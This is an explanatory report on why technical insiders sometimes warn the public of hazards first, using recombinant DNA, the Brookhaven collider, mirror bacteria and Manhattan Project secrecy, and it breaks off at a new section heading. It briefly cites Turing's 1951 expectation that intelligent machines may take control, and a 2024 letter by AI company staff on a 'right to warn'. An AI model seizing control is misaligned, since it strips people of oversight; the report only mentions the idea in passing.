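# When technical insiders warn of danger before outsiders do

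## What counts as an insider and as warning first

People who build a technology or study it closely sometimes warn the public about it before anyone else does. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, and some of them began to worry that the altered organisms might cause disease. The biochemist Paul Berg, whose own experiments prompted part of the worry, recalled in *Nature* in 2008 that the alarm came from scientists rather than from politicians, religious groups or journalists, as one might have expected. The scientists asked for a worldwide halt to the work when few people outside biology knew it existed.

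Other technical people have known of a danger for decades without telling anyone outside their companies. Companies have made PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and stain-proof fabric, since the 1940s. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared internal documents from DuPont and 3M with the published research. They found that the companies knew by 1970 that the chemicals were highly toxic when inhaled, forty years before the public health community did.

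The biologists and the company chemists both understood their own hazard better than the public did, so expertise alone cannot explain why one group spoke and the other kept quiet. The usual explanations are the novelty of the technology, the secrecy around it, closeness to the work, the type of employer, the rewards at stake, and the speaker's career stage and security (how well their income, post and reputation would survive speaking out). Testing any of these requires deciding who counts as an insider and what counts as warning first, and these choices change the results considerably.

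### Insiders, outsiders and two kinds of warning

A *project insider* works on the technology, or in the organisation, that the warning concerns. A *field insider* has the same technical skills but works elsewhere. Everyone else is an *outsider*, including regulators, journalists, campaigners and scientists from other fields, however expert they are in their own subject.

People who have left still count as project insiders for whatever they learned on the job. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, goes further, covering former workers, contractors' staff, shareholders, trainees, and job applicants who learn something during recruitment. By that definition, Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, is a project insider although he was not on the agency's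 own staff.

Project insiders and field insiders are easy to confuse in practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a 2024 open letter that argued for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Its signatories included other AI researchers as well as current and former employees of frontier AI companies, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Insiders signed the letter by either definition, but counting every signature would overstate the number of project insiders.

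Warning is also broader than whistleblowing, but much of the data on who speaks up comes from research on whistleblowers. Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), defined whistleblowing as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. They add that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice. The recombinant DNA scientists don't fit this definition, because they accused nobody of wrongdoing and Berg had the power to stop his own experiment, which he put off when other scientists objected. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as *voice*, the economist Albert Hirschman's term for objecting from within an organisation. His term for leaving is *exit*, and someone who resigns and then speaks has done both.

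An *internal warning* goes only to colleagues, managers or officials who already share the secret. A *public warning* is one that people outside the organisation or field can learn of. Researchers disagree about whether an internal warning counts as whistleblowing. Some, as Near and Miceli report, reserve the word for complaints that leave the organisation, while others include any complaint that goes past the immediate supervisor. EU law adds a category in between, the report to a competent authority. If such a report stays confidential, the public warning dates from the day its content becomes public.

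*Warning first* means giving the earliest public warning of a given danger. This report records earlier internal warnings separately, since they can precede the public one by years. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) reports that Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors at the FBI several hundred letters about unsound forensic tests between 1992 and 1997, and exposed the matter in 1998, so someone relying on newspapers in 1996 would not have known about his warnings.

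Other definitions change the order of events. In *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the research group AI Impacts collected five cases that illustrate the difficulty. Physicists building the first atomic bomb asked one another whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and the public heard of this only many years later, so insiders were first if internal warnings count. The order looks reversed in 1999, when media reports alarmed the public with claims that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create black holes that would destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director then convened a committee of physicists to assess the risk. But if the reporters got the idea from a physicist, that physicist may count as the first to warn.

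AI is a different kind of hard case, because it is unclear whether an insider or an outsider warned first. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect intelligent machines to take control at some stage, and he referred to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Butler, an outsider, was first only if he and Turing had the same danger in mind and a satire can be a warning. A claim about who was first can't be right or wrong until the danger is specified.

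### From hazard to warning in four steps

For a warning to do any good, someone has to notice the hazard, judge it serious, speak, and be listened to. In Near and Miceli's account, the observer decides whether an activity is wrongful and whether to report it, and the organisation then decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the observer. The observer's decisions match judging and speaking. Near and Miceli begin with an observer who has already seen something, so they leave out noticing, which may be the hard part with a new technology.

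It helps to distinguish noticing a danger from reporting it, because the same job can make noticing easier and reporting harder. According to the preamble to the European Union's whistleblowing directive, people who work for an organisation are often the first to know of a threat, but fear of retaliation often discourages them from reporting it. Whether they report it also depends on how they judge what they have seen. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that people who had seen apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing serious. The evidence for a danger that is still speculative is weak, however serious the danger would be.

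The steps also affect one another. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% ranked the prospect of achieving something among their two most important motives for reporting, while about 40% ranked protection from retaliation there. People who expect to be ignored may therefore never speak, and others will mistake their discouragement for timidity. The figures may not apply to technology companies, though. They reflect what people said would motivate them, and they come from the public sector, where, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes, whistleblower protections are generally stronger than in private firms. Private employees could easily give retaliation more weight.

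Each of the explanations acts on particular steps:

| Explanation | Steps it acts on | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: few people outside the field can yet judge the technology | Noticing, judging | Holds outsiders back and leaves insiders much as they were |
| Secrecy | Noticing for outsiders, speaking for insiders | Holds both back, by different means |
| Closeness to the work | Noticing, judging | Insiders see problems sooner, but familiarity may make a danger look smaller |
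| Type of employer | Speaking | A university lets its scientists publish; a company can keep results to itself |
| Reward | Judging, speaking | Income from the technology gives a person reasons to doubt the danger and to keep quiet; a payment for reporting pulls the other way |
| Career stage and security | Speaking, being heard | People with less to lose speak more readily; people with a reputation get more attention |

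Strictly speaking, the earliest public warning counts as first even if nobody noticed it. However, historians mostly find the warnings that somebody heard.

### A model with two rates

A small model shows how these effects combine. It is an illustration, and all the figures in it are invented.

Suppose a hundred insiders work on a technology. Each year, half of them notice a hazard, a fifth of those judge it serious, and a tenth of those say so in public. On average, they give 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 public warning a year. Suppose also that ten thousand outsiders follow the field. Each year, one in a thousand notices the hazard, half of those judge it serious, and a fifth of those say so in public, which also gives an average of 1 warning a year.

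If insiders and outsiders warn independently at constant yearly rates a and b, the first warning comes from an insider with probability a/(a + b), because each group's chance of warning in any short stretch of time is proportional to its rate. Warnings from either group arrive at the combined rate a + b, so the average wait for the first one is 1/(a + b) years. Sigman (2016), in *Review of the exponential distribution*, proves both results and applies them to a pair of computer monitors. If one fails at a rate of 0.25 a year and the other at 0.5, the more durable one fails first a third of the time, and the average wait for the first failure is 16 months.

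With a = b = 1, insiders are first half the time and the average wait is six months.

If the work becomes secret, insiders see as much as before, but fear of dismissal cuts the share who speak from a tenth to a fiftieth, so *a* falls to 0.2. Outsiders notice a tenth as much, so *b* falls to 0.1. Insiders are now first with probability 0.2/0.3, or 67%, and the average wait for the first warning grows to 3.3 years. The chance that any insider warns within a given year drops from 63% to 18%. The chance that nobody warns for five years rises from less than 1 in 20,000 to 22%.

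A condition can make insiders more likely to be first while making warnings later and rarer. In this case, secrecy made insiders less likely to speak, but it hindered outsiders more. The insiders' share depends on the ratio of a to b, while the wait depends on their sum. If insiders stay as frightened as they were but outsiders gain access to the work, so that b rises to 1, insiders are first only 17% of the time and the average wait shrinks to ten months. This would look like a decline if judged only by how often insiders come first.

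Sigman's proof also implies that, with the rates fixed, the time until the first warning is independent of who gives it. A warning that took ten years to arrive is just as likely to have come from an insider as one that took ten weeks. If early warnings in the historical record do come disproportionately from insiders, some assumption of the model is wrong, probably the assumption that the rates are constant. A new subject would produce this pattern, because b starts near zero, when only practitioners can follow the subject, and rises as knowledge spreads.

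It is also doubtful that insiders and outsiders warn independently, but this matters only when something links them before the first warning. An insider who speaks may well embolden others, but that does not change who warned first. Before then, an accident can alert both groups at once, and a journalist's questions can draw out an employee who would otherwise have said nothing.

### Missing cases

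Nobody can look up a and b directly, because the cases available for study are an unrepresentative sample. Gaber and colleagues could only describe what the PFAS manufacturers knew because Robert Bilott, the lawyer who first successfully sued DuPont over the chemicals, obtained internal documents through the courts. The collection held 39 documents, dated 1961 to 2006. Without the litigation, researchers would have struggled to tell a company that knew and kept quiet from one that did not know.

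Much of what insiders say never reaches an archive. According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, employees who object to a practice in the great majority of cases tell someone inside the organisation and want no bad publicity for it; they tend to disclose it outside when that fails. An internal warning that worked may leave no record except a changed design. Economists have tried to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected, but a similar estimate for technical hazards is even harder to make because there is often no offence to detect.

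The famous cases are known because somebody spoke up. Lalitha Sundaram (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, observes that one prominent account of science and existential risk grew out of scientists raising the alarm after the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard are the standard examples, and the account leaves out colleagues who shared their fears but said nothing.

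In the model, using the rates from the secret case, a historian who studies only hazards that drew a warning within five years would miss about 22% of all hazards. The average wait among the rest would be 1.9 years instead of 3.3, but the insiders' share would stay at 67%. A collection of known cases could therefore be roughly right about who warned first but badly understate the delay. Real collections probably also misrepresent who warned first, because a scientist who turns against his own project makes a better story than a regulator who warns of a danger as part of her job.

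Attempts to estimate such rates from real events run into the same problem. Grimes assumed that everyone who shares a secret has a small, constant chance per year of letting it out. He ignored discovery by outsiders, which amounts to setting b to zero. He fitted the chance to three exposed scandals: the NSA's surveillance, the FBI laboratory, and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available. His lowest estimate, from the NSA case, was about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI estimate was about 60 times higher. He took both secrets to have lasted six years, so the whole difference comes from his headcounts of 30,000 people for the NSA and 500 for the FBI, both of which he describes as rough.

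Grimes concedes that working from exposed conspiracies may push the estimates up, but replies that his other assumptions push them down and that even small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out quickly. The first reply has some force because he deliberately overstated how many people knew. Watergate is itself an exposed conspiracy, though, so citing it does little to answer the objection.

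A sample of warnings can also mislead by leaving out the ones that were wrong. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Alarms that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from government agencies or citizens' groups. That is some reason to listen to people with technical training, though it does not separate project insiders from field insiders. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* attacked the pesticide DDT and helped to start the modern environmental movement, was not a research scientist at a recognised scientific institution.

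In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four, a very different proportion from Mazur's. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Much of the difference from Mazur, whose book supplied some of the cases, comes from their test, which required that a government had regulated the supposed risk and that later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. This test is sensible for studying overregulation but too strict for counting mistaken warnings, because it excludes every false alarm that governments ignored. Hansen and Tickner also note that the case studies in the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency series that includes their chapter, were all dangers that someone had flagged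 early and nobody had acted to prevent. Those case studies therefore cannot show how often early warnings are right.

A warning has to count as first whether or not events bear it out. According to AI Impacts, Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks of recombinant DNA, though he still thought caution had been sensible given how little they knew. Counting only vindicated warnings would exclude theirs, which is one of the clearest cases of insiders warning first.

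## New technologies that only practitioners understand

One possible reason insiders sometimes warn first is that nobody else can. When a technique is new, its users know that it exists, what it can do and which experiments people are planning next. Everyone else must wait for published results, and then needs enough training to see what they imply. Outsiders eventually catch up, so the insiders' lead should be largest at the start.

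The two-rate model illustrates how fast that lead could shrink. Suppose, again with invented figures, that insiders give a steady 1 warning a year, while the outsiders' rate starts at zero and grows by 0.5 each year. If the first warning arrives at time t, the probability that it came from an insider is a/(a + b(t)), where a is the insiders' rate and b(t) is the outsiders' rate at time t. A first warning after six months then has an 80% chance of coming from an insider. The chance falls to 50% after two years and 25% after six.

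Recombinant DNA is the standard example of this mechanism. Historians have reconstructed who said what to whom in enough detail to show where being a practitioner helped and where it didn't.

### The gene isolated at Harvard

In November 1969, a team at Harvard Medical School announced that it had isolated a single gene from *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that geneticists use constantly. The team consisted of Jonathan Beckwith, an associate professor, James Shapiro, a postdoctoral fellow, and Lawrence Eron, a third-year medical student. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Team Isolates the Gene* (1969) quotes Eron as saying that they had told the press only to stress the negative side of the work. He imagined a government using viruses to put genes for sterility or docility into people through the water supply. Beckwith, more measured, said that many steps remained between isolating a bacterial gene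 and engineering a complex organism, though fewer than many people realised. Science for the People's *Heroes of Our Time* recounts that Shapiro soon announced he would quit science for political work.

The Harvard team were project insiders who warned the public very early about what governments might do with genetic engineering. They may have been the first to warn of deliberate misuse, but not of the danger that later stopped research, which was that a laboratory might create a new disease by accident.

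*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz took a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from Ethan Signer, a biologist who had become interested in genetic engineering because of the debate over the Harvard announcement. She was already uneasy about where the field was heading when she joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford as a graduate student in December 1970.

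### A telephone call about a tumour virus

Berg, a professor of biochemistry, wanted to study how genes work in animal cells and had chosen SV40, a monkey virus, to carry genes into them. Mertz's project was to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, so that the bacteria would copy the genes as they multiplied and provide a large supply for study. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a culture dish resemble cancer cells.

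In June 1971 Mertz took a three-week course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where she described her plan during a class discussion of safety. The instructor, Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist on the laboratory's research staff, feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes might escape and settle in people's intestines. On 28 June he telephoned Berg and urged him to stop. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack also complained in his last lecture of the course that nobody should be allowed to do the first and messiest experiments in secret.

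Mertz had thought more than most graduate students about the ethics of genetic engineering, but by her own account she hadn't seriously considered this risk. She told Berg she would not continue the project. Berg saw no real danger at first, and he hoped the work would help explain cancer. He consulted colleagues, including virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose building was dedicated to scientists who had died of infections caught at work. By the end of 1971 he had decided to postpone putting the DNA into bacteria. His colleague David Jackson had by then joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, but nobody in the laboratory put the product into a living cell.

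The National Library of Medicine's short history, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, states that Berg never planned to put his recombinants into bacteria. Yi's account is more convincing on this point because it draws on Berg's letters and a 1977 interview with Mertz, whose project it was.

Another internal warning came that summer from Andrew Lewis, a little-known NIH virologist who had found hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections. James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA and by then directed Cold Spring Harbor, pressed him for samples. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the possible hazards and agree to precautions first. He sent Watson's laboratory the samples a month later while lobbying his superiors for a formal policy. The NIH adopted one, but several scientists who received the viruses did not follow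 it.

Word spread among molecular biologists over the next year. In August 1972, someone at a Cold Spring Harbor meeting asked Mertz whether she had put her hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, and she said she had sterilised it instead because of the hazard. In September, about 50 molecular biologists from 12 countries met in Basel and spent an evening discussing the uses and hazards of joining DNA.

Berg and others then organised a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses, which met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 scientists came. The organisers made no effort to invite the press, though they published the proceedings afterwards. The participants reviewed the known viruses and found no evidence that any of them caused cancer in people. They agreed less on how much risk to accept. Francis Black of Yale argued that even if five or ten people died,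 this might be a small loss compared with the lives that a cure for cancer would save. Watson objected that those who died might have no connection with the research. Berg later had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All had been exposed to the virus, although none had fallen ill.

### From a conference vote to a moratorium

Meanwhile, joining DNA had become much easier. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. Mertz and Ronald Davis, a new assistant professor at Stanford, published this finding in November 1972 and pointed out that it let researchers join any two pieces of DNA that contained the sequence.

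Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, whose laboratory had supplied the enzyme, went further. Working with Stanley Cohen of Stanford, he joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA found in bacteria. Each carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and the combined ring worked inside living *E. coli*. Cohen wanted to say nothing until they had published, but Boyer described the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual specialist meeting in New Hampshire.

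That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, Ziff and Sedat, asked the conference's chairs to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The chairs, Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the NIH, and Dieter Söll of Yale, found time on the last morning, when many participants had left. Within about half an hour, those who remained had voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee and agreed to publish the request. The Singer-Söll letter, published in *Science* in September 1973, warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. Neither Fredrickson nor Yi records an earlier public warning about this hazard.

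The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He met six colleagues, including Watson, at MIT in April 1974, and they decided to ask scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The Academy released their letter at a press conference in July.

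Eleven people signed the letter, not all of them because they were alarmed. Fredrickson repeats the journalist John Lear's account that Cohen, whom Berg had kept off the committee, worried that it would single out his line of research. Cohen threatened to write his own letter, and Berg invited him to sign. Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that every laboratory observed the moratorium.

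The second and more famous Asilomar conference met in February 1975 to decide whether the moratorium should end. Berg chose the guests, who included about 150 scientists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until it was over. Most participants agreed that research should resume with safeguards but that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement. An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories.

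| Date | Who spoke | Relation to the work | Internal or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Beckwith, Shapiro and Eron, from associate professor to student | Project insiders | Public, about misuse |
| June 1971 | Pollack, research staff at Cold Spring Harbor | Field insider | Internal |
| August 1971 | Lewis, junior NIH virologist | Project insider, on his own hybrids | Internal |
| Late 1971 | Berg, professor, suspends the experiment | Project insider | Internal |
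| June 1973 | Ziff and Sedat, researchers at Cambridge | Field insiders | Internal |
| September 1973 | Singer of the NIH and Söll of Yale | Field insiders | Public |
| July 1974 | Berg and ten others, mostly senior | Project and field insiders | Public |
| February 1975 | About 150 scientists at Asilomar | Mostly project and field insiders | Public once the conference ended |

The 1973 letter fits a wider pattern in which junior people raise a concern and senior people publish it.

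### Knowing the technique and knowing the danger

The history of recombinant DNA supports the novelty explanation in one important respect. From November 1972, anyone could read in a scientific journal how to join DNA from different sources, so secrecy cannot explain why outsiders raised no alarm. The first public warning came ten months later, from molecular biologists. Outsiders either never saw the paper or could not tell what it meant.

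But others in the field noticed the danger before the people closest to the new technique did. Berg and Mertz were designing the experiment, and Pollack had to point out the hazard to them. Two years later, Boyer described the new plasmids, and other people in the audience asked for a discussion of the risks. The first public warning therefore came from field insiders, but the case contradicts any version of the explanation in which the people doing the work see the danger first.

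Training probably explains why Pollack saw the problem and Berg's group did not. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes a 1975 interview with Norton Zinder, one of the scientists who had met at MIT. Zinder said that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the procedures microbiologists use to avoid infecting themselves. Berg's group thought of SV40 as a tool for moving genes, while Pollack taught people how to handle it. Pollack could see the problem because he knew about tumour viruses and happened to hear what Stanford was planning, which few people outside the field could have known in 1971.

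*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) notes that judging how serious the danger was often required different expertise, in virology, bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease, which the participants probably lacked. At the conference, Ephraim Anderson, who directed a public laboratory in London that dealt with intestinal infections, asked the members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms capable of causing epidemics. They admitted that they had too little. Anderson later described the conference participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad". He and a British colleague, William Smith, presented evidence that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories, was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria.

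His complaint was somewhat overstated. Stanley Falkow, another speaker, had medical training and knew bacteria extremely well. The panel's report did include calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but according to Fredrickson, the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. Expertise in bacteria also didn't always make people less worried. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had responded to the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions in some areas. Still, scientists did not dismiss the idea that K-12 turning into an epidemic germ was a serious hazard until a further meeting examined the question in 1977.

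Twenty years later, Berg and Singer wrote that the scientists who had expected no risk at all were right. By then, researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it wrote its rules, thinks it unfair to judge the conference by what people learned afterwards. He has a point, since several of the banned experiments were the only way to find out whether the risks were real. But the outcome matters for the novelty explanation, because it suggests that practitioners' advantage over outsiders was much greater in knowing what someone could now make than in knowing whether it would hurt anybody.

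The insiders' lead is harder to trace after 1973. Within a few years there were town meetings, congressional hearings and lawsuits, and people with no training in molecular biology were among the loudest critics. Outsiders seem to have raised concerns at a higher rate as knowledge spread, though insiders had spread much of that knowledge themselves, through two letters and a conference attended by many reporters. No one knows how long outsiders would have taken to raise the alarm on their own.

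### Politics and the fear of regulation

Novelty also doesn't explain why the scientists suggested stopping the experiments. Peterson observes that in most fields, a similar discussion would have led colleagues only to urge one another to be careful.

The political climate probably made a difference. Opposition to the Vietnam War had led many American scientists to ask whom their work served. Beckwith belonged to Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, and more moderate colleagues also believed they had a duty to tell the public about the social effects of research. Bioethics was becoming a field at the same time. Singer's husband was a trustee of the Hastings Center, one of its first institutions. When Berg dined at the couple's home in 1970, another guest was Leon Kass, who soon published a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology. People who had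 spent several years in such conversations were more likely to take Pollack's call seriously. But the climate cannot have been enough on its own, because Mertz had absorbed more of it than most and still did not notice the infection hazard.

The less flattering explanation for these warnings is that insiders fear outside control. At Asilomar in 1975, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried aloud that the panel's recommendations would turn into legislation. On the third evening, a group of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that the session strengthened the scientists' resolve to reach agreement the next morning and show that they could finish what they had begun.

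Fear of legislation helps to explain why the scientists agreed on rules, but it explains less about why anyone spoke up in the first place, because the lawyers spoke almost four years after Pollack's call and 17 months after the Singer-Söll letter. If anything, that fear was a reason to keep quiet. Berg and Singer recall that some scientists thought the public debate itself was the great threat, because it might bring crippling restrictions. When the Academy first received the letter, Paul Marks, who chaired one of its medical divisions, was as concerned about unreasonably gloomy predictions as about the hazards.

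Commercial interests were still small when the first warnings came, although they grew quickly once gene cloning worked.

### An alarm that began outside physics

The physics behind the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory was at least as hard for outsiders to follow as gene splicing. The machine was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999, before it started, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who had seen an article about the collider and asked whether it might create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not. He mentioned another speculative possibility, that the collisions might produce an exotic form of matter that would convert everything it touched, and explained why he thought that was implausible too.

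Newspapers picked up the story, and the laboratory's director appointed the committee of physicists described earlier, which included Wilczek. The committee found no credible danger. It argued, among other things, that cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

This partly settles whether a physicist gave the reporters the idea. Wilczek introduced the second scenario to general readers, but he presented it as nothing to worry about, which is hardly a warning. Wagner, who was not one of the people building the machine, was the first to raise the possibility of black holes, so in this case the technology's newness did not make insiders the first to warn.

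The physicists may have said little because they understood the subject and there was nothing to warn about, as a defender of the novelty explanation could argue. But the recombinant DNA scientists did warn, and they were also wrong about the danger. The collider shows more clearly that people can raise a danger without being able to judge it. Wagner only needed to have heard of the machine in terms he could follow, whereas hardly anyone outside molecular biology had heard of recombinant DNA at all before September 1973.

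### Mirror bacteria

The closest recent parallel to the Berg letter is a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one of them. DNA, for example, always twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that such bacteria could be extremely dangerous.

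Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule would not fit the receptors, just as a left hand does not fit a right-handed glove. The same problem could affect animals and crops, and the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might not recognise mirror bacteria either. Mirror bacteria could still grow, because some nutrients have no left or right form. The paper argued that nobody should create mirror life unless new evidence removes these concerns.

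Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life had wanted to create it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had taken early steps towards a mirror cell. Common Dreams, citing the *Guardian*, reports that she changed course in 2023 after studying the risks. James Smith, who helped coordinate the paper and now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of it, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that everyone who had previously said they wanted to make mirror life was now calling for nobody to do so.

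The people building towards mirror life do not seem to have started the inquiry into its risks, although this sounds like a case of insiders warning first. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces the inquiry to a suggestion from a member of the biosecurity staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist known for his work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Esvelt became alarmed, but he was not an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he described the problem to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled too. Adamala's worries also began with questions from biosecurity experts, according to a *USA Today* report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent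 Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

Practitioners had plenty of time to notice the danger of mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) dates the first warning by scientists to 1992, and slides from the National Academies quote a 2010 *WIRED* article saying that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to limit its growth. These remarks had little effect. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the Harvard geneticist George Church and his co-author Ed Regis were still enthusiastic about mirror organisms in their book *Regenesis*. They proposed that the organisms would be safe because they would not interact with the rest of life. Church later signed the warning in *Science*, which identifies much the same property as the source of the danger. The facts about mirror molecules had been available to him all along, but someone had since asked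 how an immune system would respond to them.

Outsiders had longer to think about mirror life than about recombinant DNA. Only two years passed between Mertz describing her plan and Boyer announcing that he could make working recombinants, and few people outside the field could have caught up in that time. Mirror life had been in books and magazines for over a decade while its construction remained far off. If practitioners have a lead because others have not yet heard of their work, that lead should be small for a technology that people discuss long before they can build it, and this is roughly what happened with mirror life.

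The working group also avoided the main weakness of Asilomar. Smith says that it asked leading immunologists and ecologists, as well as synthetic biologists, to find a flaw in the argument before publication, and that they could not rule the danger out. This makes the warning better founded than the one in 1974, though hardly certain. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* quotes a record of a UK government meeting, according to which many of the risks will remain poorly understood unless mirror life comes into being.

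Governments and scientific bodies responded quickly. The UK's chief scientific adviser chaired that meeting in January 2025, within weeks of the paper, and scientists and policy specialists met in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the paper's recommendations the same month. Debate then turned to research that might make mirror life easier to create. Many biologists make individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and may be useful as drugs, while others are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that the two lines of work might together lead to a mirror cell. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make one was growing, since laboratories had already produced mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic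 material.

Mirror life still did not exist in November 2026, when *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it could be created in 10 to 30 years. However, Smith mentions that Church thinks it could happen within a couple of years.

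## Secrecy and the scientists of the Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the atomic bomb worked for the US Army in wartime and, unlike the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA and mirror life, were not free to publish their concerns. Hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project knew there was a danger to discuss.

Secrecy of this kind holds back insiders as well as outsiders, because it cuts insiders off from one another and lets their employer treat a warning as a breach of security. There may then be no warning at all. If the secret is perfect, the outsiders' rate in the two-rate model is zero, and any first warning must come from an insider, however rarely insiders speak. So it is not surprising that the bomb's first critics had worked on it. It is more useful to ask whether they spoke, to whom, and how far their objections got.

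### The physicists who asked for secrecy

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than the Army. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, realised that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron split it, a large enough lump could sustain a chain reaction. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and wanted to give it to the British Admiralty on condition that the Admiralty kept the idea secret.

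In January 1939 physicists announced that neutrons split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, feared a German bomb. According to the project's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, he and a few other foreign-born physicists tried that spring to stop all publication on fission by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused, apparently because one letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Papers continued to appear for about another year, and the historian Weart also found that self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to which journal editors could send papers they were unsure about publishing. Compliance was voluntary, but the system worked well.

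Smyth counts Enrico Fermi, who was working with Szilard on uranium, among the campaigners for secrecy, but Byers shows that Fermi was reluctant. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

Szilard wanted physicists and governments opposed to Hitler to take the danger seriously without alerting Germany. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support work on uranium. The strategy succeeded, but it left him with a much smaller audience when he came to fear the American bomb. From 1943 the US Office of Censorship also asked periodicals to omit details of atomic energy, so outsiders had little chance of working out what was happening.

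### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

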